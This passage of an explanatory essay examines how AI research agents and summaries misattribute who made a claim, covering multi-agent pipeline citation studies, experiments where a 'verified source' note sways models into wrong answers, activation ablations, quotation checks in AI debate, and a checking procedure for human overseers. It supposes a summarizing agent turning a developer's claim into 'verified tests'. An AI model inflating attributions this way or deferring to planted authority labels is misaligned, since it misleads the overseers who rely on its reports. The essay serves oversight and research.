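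GPT-5 mini judged imperfectly, choosing the same label as the human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The models are also no longer new. TrajectoryKit used a small open-weight model throughout, while the other two systems used their strongest models for the orchestrator and weaker ones for agents earlier in the chain. Hirsch and colleagues think these model choices explain much of the pattern, but they did not test this by swapping models.

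They also tried two simple repairs on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with snippets of the original pages. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%, but the margins of error are wide enough that this could be due to chance. The stronger result came from the snippets, which raised the share of correct citations from 87.6% to 94.1%.

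None of the four error types concerns who made a claim. If AI-Q's final report stated as fact that the filter had passed every test and cited the developer's own web page, the citation would probably count as correct.

Attribution errors can accumulate when summaries are themselves summarized. If a file with 200 attributed statements passed through three agents, and each kept 95% of the correct attributions it received, about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) would still be right at the end and about 29 would be wrong. For only 10 to be wrong, each agent would have to keep 98.3%.

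This sum assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently and that none of them corrects an earlier one. If all three misattributed the same 10 statements, only those 10 would be wrong. The actual number of errors is probably between these two figures, because some attributions are harder than others. The hard ones are often nested, so the errors would include statements like the one the developer passed on from a tester.

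### How a label affects the next model

A wrong attribution can mislead a model as well as a person. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. For seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

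The researchers also attributed the same wrong answers to the user, with the note "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]". Most models accepted these answers less often from the user than from the verified source. OLMo-2 accepted them about equally often from both, and Gemini again resisted both.

The models responded to how authoritative the note sounded as well as to its presence. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and "verified source" changed the most, though the two wordings in between did not always fall in order.

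Some of this is reasonable. The regulator in the earlier example should also give more weight to a reliable speaker than to an unreliable one. But "verified source" names nobody and gives no reason to believe that anyone verified anything. Any writer can add the label, including a model writing a summary. If one agent turned "the developer reports that the filter passed" into "verified tests show that the filter passed", the next agent would probably trust the result more than it should. This is an inference, since Kumar and Chopra wrote the notes themselves and did not test chains of summaries.

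They did find that some models represent a source's endorsement differently from a user's. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, with and without each kind of note. The average difference gives a direction, *v*. To remove that direction from an internal state *h*, they subtracted the part of *h* that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

(Here *v* has length 1, and the dot product h · v measures how far *h* points that way.) They then repeated the questions with the wrong answers. These are the changes in how often one model, Qwen3.5, agreed with them, in percentage points:

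| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |

Each removal mostly affected the kind of speaker it came from. GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 behaved similarly, but in OLMo-2 the effects could not be separated. Kumar and Chopra conclude that developers need to test the two kinds of deference separately, because a model that has learned not to flatter its users may still accept whatever it reads.

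Overseers mainly need models to distinguish between two sources, such as a developer and an independent tester, but the experiment does not show whether models do this. Its notes also contradicted facts the models had already learned. A safety reviewer's model has usually learned nothing about a new filter, so it would have even less information to check a misleading label against.

In the *Cited but Unused* experiment, small models made the opposite mistake and sometimes relied on memory instead of the passage. Training a model to rely more, or less, on all its sources would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. The model has to judge which source to rely on, and to do that it has to match each claim to the right name.

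### What a quotation check proves

Software can easily check a quotation by searching for the same words in the source. Some research on AI debate has used this check. In these debates, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about texts that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the text, and software marked for the judge whether each quotation matched it. Human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

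A match shows that the words are in the text, but not who says them. This follows from how the check works and is not a finding of the debate experiments. Suppose a captain in one of the stories lies to the crew about how much fuel is left. A debater could quote the lie as evidence about the fuel, and the software would correctly mark the quote as verified.

The same gap would let through real errors, such as ChatGPT's misattributed quotation about the minerals deal. METR's May review presents another problem because its executive summary uses the words "automating R&D in any domain is very low" twice, first in describing Anthropic's argument and later in giving METR's own view. A search for those words would find both passages but would not show which speaker a summary should name.

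More recent systems add a second test. Hirsch and colleagues required the evidence for each sentence to appear word for word in the agent's inputs, then asked a model whether that evidence fully supported the sentence. The second test could catch a wrong speaker if the evidence includes the words that introduce the statement. For example, the casebook line "The driver had ample time to act" is an exact match and seems to support the claim "Judge Harmon found that the driver had ample time to act". A checker would also need the words that introduce the line, "In her brief she argues", to see that it is an argument from a brief and not Harmon's finding.

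Hirsch and colleagues used a separate label for snippets that lose necessary context, and applied it to 3.8% of AI-Q's snippets and 6.4% of MS-Agent's. They tested whether the full document supports each snippet, so a snippet that drops "she argues" should fail. But this depends on a model detecting the omission, and the published results do not show how many of the failures involved a speaker.

Debate has an advantage over an ordinary summary because the opposing model has a reason to object. It can quote the words that identify the speaker, such as "In her brief she argues". The software will verify that quotation too, and the judge can then compare the two. Researchers could measure how well this works by giving one debater a quotation from an unreliable character and counting how often the opponent points out who is speaking.

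### A checking procedure

An overseer who receives a summary of a layered source could check it like this:

1. Mark each sentence that could change the decision if it turned out to have a different speaker.
2. Find the passage that the sentence rests on. Search for the exact words if there is a quotation.
3. Read outwards from the passage, looking for cues, headings and the person behind "we", and write down the attribution chain.
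4. Read on to the end of the section to see whether an outer speaker accepts, doubts or rejects the statement.
5. Look for notes on access, funding and redactions, to learn who supplied the evidence and who could have withheld some of it.
6. Put the speaker's name into the sentence, or write that the speaker is unknown.

In the constructed summary, independent reviewers credit Anthropic's safeguards. The third step would show that the confidence in the safeguards is Anthropic's, the fourth would reveal METR's doubts about them, and the fifth would show that the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's report.

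The main drawback of checking is the time it takes. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about 10 minutes to compare a single sentence with the material an agent had received. They were choosing among labels for citation errors, so reconstructing an attribution chain could take longer. At 10 minutes a sentence, checking a 40-sentence summary would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If only ten of the sentences could change the decision, checking those would take 1 hour and 40 minutes.

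Spot checks take less time and can show that a summary is unreliable, but they miss most of the errors. In the file of 200 statements, three agents have left 29 wrong. An overseer who spent 3 hours and 20 minutes checking 20 statements at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. But the overseer would find only about three of the 29, and would have just a one-in-ten chance of checking any particular statement. The overseer therefore needs to check each sentence that could decide the matter.

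A provenance record for each passage would speed up the third step, if whoever made the record identified the speakers correctly. The checks also have to happen before anyone acts on the summary. The two American judges who withdrew rulings in July 2025 already had review procedures, but their offices published drafts that had not gone through them.

The most important sentences may merit independent checks by two people. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators agreed well but not perfectly (kappa 0.71), and a third person settled the disagreements. Having two people check each of ten sentences would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of combined work, or about $117 at the $35 an hour that Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students. A lawyer or a safety engineer would cost considerably more.
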